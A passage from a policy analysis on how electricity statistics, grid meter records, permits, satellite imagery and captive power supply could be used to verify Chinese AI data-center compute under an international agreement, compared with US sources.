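The NEA has two very different figures for 2025. An annual report it compiled put the electricity use of China's computing centers at 170 TWh, according to Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026). Its monthly series implies about 63 TWh for January to October 2025 and 7.3 TWh for October alone, calculated from the 2026 figures and their growth rates. If November and December were similar to October, the year's total was about 78 TWh, less than half the annual report's figure.

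The gap between 78 and 170 TWh equals an average draw of 10.5 GW, about ten times the computing capacity of the New Carlisle campus. That uncertainty is too large for any secret data center to stand out.

Figures for other years are just as far apart. Ye (2025), in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, collected several of them for Carbon Brief. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants’ Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025) gives 140 TWh for 2024. Caixin's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China’s Power Grid* (2025) repeats that number but also quotes a BloombergNEF forecast that implies about 100 TWh. The lowest figure for 2024 comes from *人工智能从“训练为主”转向“训练与推理并重* (2026), by the state broadcaster's website 央视网, which reported that internet data services used about 50 TWh in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2024.

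| Year | Estimate | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 200 TWh | China Daily report that the government reposted (Ye) |
| 2022 | 77 TWh | Government figure (Ye) |
| 2024 | Just over 50 TWh | Implied by the internet data services category (央视网) |
| 2024 | 100 TWh | International Energy Agency (Ye) |
| 2024 | 140 TWh | Caixin |
| Early 2025 | 200 TWh | Goldman Sachs (Ye) |
| 2025 | About 78 TWh | Implied by the internet data services category |
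| 2025 | 170 TWh | NEA annual report (Global Times) |

Data centers can't have cut their consumption by 60 percent between 2020 and 2022 while the industry was growing, so the estimates in the first two rows must be based on different definitions or methods.

*Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) reports that totals based on meters miss data centers that share a meter with offices or a campus, and that official statistics often file data centers under broader categories. For example, the electricity used by a bank's server hall may be counted as the bank's consumption. These two problems probably explain much of the gap between the NEA's two figures for 2025.

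Analysts can also estimate power use by multiplying the number of server racks by assumed figures for how full and how busy they are. Wang and colleagues report that the utilization of IT equipment ranges from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, and PUE from about 1.1 to over 2.0. Ye puts China's average PUE at 1.48 at the end of a three-year efficiency plan, against a 2025 target of 1.25 for large data centers. Using the average instead of the target raises an estimate by 18 percent. Companies may also underreport. The same problems affect global estimates, which range from 196 to 1,200 TWh for data center consumption in 2020.

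Forecasts for 2030 have risen quickly. In 2025, Caixin cited a government-linked institute's projection of 400 TWh. A year later, am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* (2026) gave the NEA's estimate as 800 TWh, or 6 percent of national consumption. Part of that rise may come from a wider definition of what is counted.

### Figures for provinces and single sites

Grid companies and local governments release some local figures, usually to show that the digital economy is growing. *我国前 10 月全社会用电量同比增长 3.7%*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that data centers in Gui'an used 3.367 TWh in the first ten months of 2026. That is an average draw of 461 MW for all the data centers in one development zone, which satellite analysts could compare with their own estimates.

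The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *用電激增原因變了 大陸「這一地」算力耗電超過冷氣機* relays more figures from Chinese state television. In Jiangsu province, 106 computing companies used over 1.3 TWh in July, which works out to about 16 MW each on average. In the city of Changshu, computing demand peaked at 200 MW, about 4.1 percent of the city's load. In northern Hebei, 11 computing centers cut their combined draw by 100.64 MW in under ten minutes to help the grid through an evening peak.

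To produce these figures, grid companies must be able to identify data centers among their customers. The Hebei figure also shows that they can measure a change at a group of named sites within minutes.

Some releases give growth rates without a starting level. S&P Global reports that consumption at Huawei's data center in Gui'an rose 56.9 percent in 2025, and am730 reports that computing at Inner Mongolia's national hub grew by an average of 66.5 percent a year over three years, to about 4.6 times its starting level. Neither report gives a figure in megawatts. If a single year's consumption became known, researchers could calculate the other years from the published growth rates.

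Officials choose which local figures to publish, and they are unlikely to include those for a sensitive site. The figures are therefore most useful for checking sites that China is willing to publicize.

### What the state holds

The grid companies read large customers' meters remotely, typically every 15 minutes, but they know much less about the equipment behind the meter. Wang and colleagues write that several agencies oversee data center development and often leave grid companies out of early planning. A grid company usually gets involved when the site needs a connection, and it relies on the demand that the customer declares, without details such as the number of racks or the type of cooling. This declared demand is the nearest Chinese equivalent of an interconnection request, and the public doesn't see it.

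Energy officials have their own data on large energy users. China's Energy Conservation Law sets extra duties for companies that use energy equal to at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year, and since 2017 the government has been connecting these companies to an online monitoring system. At the standard conversion of 0.1229 kg of coal per kilowatt-hour, the threshold is about 81 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, an average draw of 9.3 MW. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 9 MW at full load, so it would fall just below the threshold. However, authorities can add companies that use half as much.

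The industry ministry (工业和信息化部) also inspects data centers' energy efficiency. Under its 2024 handbook for these inspections, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册*, companies check themselves before officials review the results. The handbook also covers how to calculate a site's measured PUE. Officials may therefore hold the PUE that a foreign inspector would need, though some of the inputs come from the company.

Grid companies could also search their records for unregistered data centers. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which software distinguished data centers from other buildings with over 85 to 90 percent accuracy, mainly by their high, steady load. Software that accurate could still flag far more ordinary buildings than data centers, because data centers are rare. Ye reports that China had 449 at the end of 2023. If these were among 100,000 buildings and the software correctly classified 90 percent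 of both data centers and other buildings, it would find about 404 data centers and wrongly flag nearly 10,000 other buildings. Wang and colleagues suggest concentrating on areas with dense, stable loads and checking a sample by hand, which would help.

Chinese law gives officials several reasons to keep all of this confidential. *互联网经济统计报表制度*, a set of survey forms from the National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局), quotes the Statistics Law, which requires companies to report truthfully and on time and statisticians to protect state secrets, trade secrets and personal information. China's rules on open government also exempt state secrets from disclosure and usually protect trade secrets. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

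These laws give the government grounds to refuse access to data center meter readings, but they also leave it a lot of discretion. They don't mention such readings, and the Statistics Law's confidentiality duty applies to statisticians, not grid companies. China's leaders could probably decide on their own to give an inspector the readings. By contrast, the 2018 law that protects responses to EIA surveys would prevent the agency from giving them to inspectors unless Congress made an exception.

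### Chinese counterparts of American filings

Government approvals can also show how much energy a Chinese data center is expected to use before it opens. Under rules in force since 2023, a new project generally needs an energy-conservation review if it will use at least 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent or 5 GWh of electricity a year. A data center drawing an average of 0.6 MW exceeds the electricity threshold. Provincial and local development commissions post some of the approvals online, and the more detailed ones give the expected annual energy use and a maximum PUE.

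These approvals are easy to misread because China converts electricity into coal equivalent in two ways. One counts only the energy in the electricity, at 0.1229 kg per kilowatt-hour. The other counts the coal a power plant would burn to generate it, at roughly 0.3 kg. An approval for 100,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year means an average draw of 93 MW by the first method and 38 MW by the second.

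Companies also register investment projects on a national online platform. Entries give the project's name, owner and location, and often its planned size, but the companies write them. New substations at 110 kilovolts and above need an environmental assessment, which local environment bureaus normally post for comment. The assessment lists the transformers, which indicate how much power the site can draw. For example, a site with three 100 megavolt-ampere transformers, designed to keep running if one fails, can draw about 190 MW. Tenders for servers, construction and grid equipment can give dates and quantities, especially when the buyer is state-owned.

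In an investigation published in July 2025, Bloomberg News used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to identify 39 planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, two regions in western China. Their operators intended to install more than 115,000 NVIDIA chips that the United States doesn't allow companies to sell to China, most of them in a single compound in Xinjiang. At the H100 rate, 115,000 chips would need about 210 MW.

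Reporters visited the area but couldn't confirm that the operators had the chips, and American officials doubted that so many restricted chips were in China. The documents were good evidence of plans and locations but, like an American interconnection request, weak evidence of computing.

*Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) also uses public sources to map China's largest data center clusters. It places most of them in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar farms produce more than the grid can absorb. Such a map helps a searcher decide where to buy satellite images. But Beijing can tell local governments to publish less, and a site the state wanted to hide would probably never appear in public records.

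### Huawei at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese data center. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the campus had 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI used satellite images, its own cooling model, company disclosures, and the availability and efficiency of Huawei's chips. For Abilene, by contrast, analysts could compare six estimates of capacity.

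The campus has three zones. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the west and south, because the northern buildings lack the cooling capacity typical of AI data centers. In June 2025 only one building was running, with 42 MW. A second brought the total to 87 MW in May 2026, and a third brought it to 170 MW by August 18.

Epoch AI looked for spinning fans to decide whether a building was running. Some satellites photograph each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan shows colored fringes. An image from March 2026 showed condensed vapor above some cooling towers at the oldest building. The next building had towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May its fans were spinning and cars were parked outside.

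A local government notice is evidence for the date of the next expansion, but not for the 170 MW. Around September 23, officials announced that another building had passed a completion filing. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished, since an August image showed almost no construction. It allowed three more months for Huawei to install servers, and therefore expects 216 MW from about December 22.

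The estimate depends heavily on an assumption that about 76 percent of the racks hold equipment. That is the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, which includes other companies' data centers, so Huawei's own rate could differ. If every rack were full and power rose in proportion, the campus would have about 224 MW of IT power instead of 170 MW, and 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. The higher power figure is still within Epoch AI's usual margin of error, which for 170 MW runs from about 121 to 238 MW.

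The forecast for 2028 depends even more on Huawei's claims. The next building can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips. Epoch AI multiplies that by 76 percent and assumes the building will use a Huawei chip that isn't yet shipping in volume, which gives an additional 135 MW.

As at other sites, the images don't show how heavily the chips are used. At a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, a campus with 170 MW of IT power would draw 204 to 238 MW with every server running at its rated power. A few months of readings from Inner Mongolia Power would show how much of that Huawei uses. National statistics are too coarse to show this, because the whole campus would account for only about 1.5 percent of the national draw for internet data services in October.

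### The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

When the Chinese state set out to end cryptocurrency mining in 2021, it tried to find buildings full of computers that their owners wanted to hide, and it could use the grid companies' records to do so.

The large Bitcoin mines were easy to find. In June 2021 Sichuan province ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within days. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks Bitcoin mining, put China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing power at 46 percent in April and zero in July and August.

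By September China's share had returned to about 22 percent, and in January 2022 it was 21 percent. Cambridge gets its data from mining pools, which locate miners by their internet addresses, and miners can fake a location. Some had probably kept working in secret and pretended to be abroad. The Bitcoin network drew very roughly 12 GW at the time, so 21 percent would be about 2.5 GW. By October 2025, more than four years after the ban, the industry tracker Hashrate Index put China at about 14 percent. The network was drawing around 20 GW by then, so China's share would be nearly 3 GW.

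Much of this load probably came from small operations. Jiangsu's communications regulator searched internet traffic and found 4,502 addresses that were mining, which together used about 260,000 kWh a day. That is 2.4 kW per address, about the draw of one mining machine and too small to stand out in electricity records. Inner Mongolia set up a hotline for the public to report mines, which suggests that officials there didn't expect to find them all from meter data.

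Local officials also had reasons not to look for cryptocurrency mines. The mines bought hydropower and coal power that would otherwise have gone unsold. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, the former Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had supported a company with more than 160,000 mining machines, which used about 10 percent of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. According to investigators, he had officials write false reports and reclassify the company's electricity use.

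The Fuzhou case is a reason to be cautious about the NEA's series. If local officials could move a tenth of a city's consumption into another category, they could do the same with a data center's. So an incomplete Chinese declaration wouldn't prove that Beijing was cheating, because local officials might have hidden a site from Beijing too.

The mining ban is in some respects a harsh test of detection, because a miner can work alone with a few machines, whereas a large training run needs thousands of linked chips that China finds hard to get. A secret training network of 20 sites using 9 MW each would be much easier to find in meter data than single machines. But the government wanted to find the miners' load, so the ban doesn't show whether a load could be found if the government were helping to hide it.

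### Captive supply

Chinese industry has generated its own electricity for decades. At the end of 2015, companies had more than 100 GW of coal plants that mainly served their own factories. The best-known private network belongs to Weiqiao, a textile and aluminum group in Shandong province. Weiqiao built its own power plants and lines and for years ran them separately from State Grid.

In 2017 the authorities made Weiqiao's aluminum company close 2.68 million tonnes a year of smelting capacity that lacked proper approval. Smelters use about 13.5 MWh per tonne, so at full output this capacity would have drawn about 4.1 GW. The smelters were enormous buildings that nobody had hidden, and the company sold shares in Hong Kong, but State Grid's meters would have shown little or none of the load. A data center on a network like Weiqiao's would buy its electricity from the industrial group, and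 its power use would look like a small change in the output of a very large coal plant.

New data centers are more likely to use wind and solar power. In June 2026, the head of the NEA said the government would encourage suitable computing sites to connect directly to renewable plants, and would plan smaller sites in the east together with local generation and microgrids (中国新闻网, *人工智能爆发式增长带动用电量激增*, 2026). Ma notes that direct connections appear in the energy plan for 2026 to 2030 but not in the previous one.

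So far, data centers' own power sources seem to hide only part of their load from grid records. Tencent's microgrid at Huailai, in Hebei, supplies about 15 percent of the data center's annual demand, according to Caixin, and rooftop solar usually covers less than 5 percent. A large AI center at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, has its own wind farm, but 聯合新聞網 does not report how much of the center's power it supplies.

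The share of data center power that bypasses the grid meter will probably rise. Chinese rules from May 2025 require renewable plants on direct lines to supply at least 30 percent of a customer's electricity, which would keep at least 90 MW off the grid meter at a 300 MW site. The same rules require separate meters for generation and for electricity used on site, so there should still be a record of that power.

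Renewable plants are also much harder to hide than gas engines. Wind turbines might average 35 percent of their capacity, so supplying an average of 90 MW would take about 260 MW of turbines, or 40 large ones. Coal plants at existing factories would hide a data center's power supply better.

Some of what officials call green supply still passes through the ordinary meter. Under a target that am730 describes, new data centers at the national computing hubs should get 80 percent of their power from renewable sources, and they can do this partly by buying green power through the public grid.

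### The United States and China compared

The table covers declared or at least known sites. The last column covers a government that wants to mislead another, which is the case an agreement has to guard against.

| Evidence | Country | Public? | Holder | Finest detail | Delay | Risk of falsification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connection requests | US | Mostly totals | Utilities, grid operators | Site | Months | Low, but sizes are inflated |
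| | China | No | Grid companies | Site | Unknown | High |
| Permits and project filings | US | Often | State and local agencies | Building or generator | Usually before construction | Low |
| | China | Some | Local governments | Project, sometimes substation | Usually before construction | Medium, mainly by omission |
| Consumption statistics | US | Yes | EIA | Utility and customer class | Up to a year | Low |
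| | China | Yes | NEA | National total for data services | Three weeks | Medium, by changing categories |
| Revenue meters | US | No | Utilities | Site, 15 to 60 minutes | Almost none for the holder | Low to medium |
| | China | No | State-owned grid companies | Site, about 15 minutes | Almost none for the holder | High |
| On-site generation | US | Permits mostly, output rarely | Agencies, operators | Generator | Months | Medium |
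| | China | Rarely | Operators, grid companies | Generator | Unknown | High |
| Satellite images | Both | For sale | Private companies, governments | Building | Days to months | Low for capacity |
| Treaty meters | Both | No | Both sides | Site, hourly or finer | As agreed | Low if each side owns a meter |

Neither the United States nor China publishes the power use of individual data centers, but more related evidence is public about American sites. A Chinese analyst can read an American site's generator permit, tax agreement and utility case online, and can buy readings from sensors near the power lines. An American analyst studying Horinger has satellite images, Huawei's announcements and a completion notice. American intelligence agencies may well know more, but their findings are hard to use in public without exposing how they got them.

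If an agreement required both sides to hand over the same documents, China would reveal much more than it learned, because it can already get many of the American ones. Its negotiators would want something in return. American negotiators might answer that their companies have been giving this information away for years.

The two governments would also face different problems in delivering the data they promised. The US government doesn't hold most of its data, so it would need one law requiring private operators and hundreds of utilities to hand over readings, and another allowing it to share them with a foreign government. The Chinese government already controls its readings and could deliver them quickly, but that control also gives inspectors less reason to trust them.

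An agreement would therefore have to ask China for more ways to check its records. Wang and colleagues propose that each data center register its rated IT power, cooling type and number of racks, and provide a direct link to its meter data. They want this for energy planning, but it is close to what a verifier needs. For every site, a Chinese declaration could give the account number with its electricity supplier, even if that is a private industrial grid, along with the energy-conservation review and the meter readings since the site opened.

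Old readings are useful because inspectors can compare them with satellite images that China didn't control, and a forger would have to guess what those images showed on each date. At Horinger, a third building started up between mid-May and mid-August 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the campus's capacity rose by 83 MW of IT power, or about 104 MW at a PUE of 1.25. Inner Mongolia Power's records should show a large step up in power use in those months. If they don't, either Epoch AI was wrong about the building or someone altered the records, and a visit could determine which.

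The agreement would mainly have to ask the United States for legal authority and coverage. EIA's proposed survey couldn't meet this need, because an inspector would need readings at least monthly and the agency couldn't legally share what it collected. Coverage would have to include the gas plants that supply some American sites directly.
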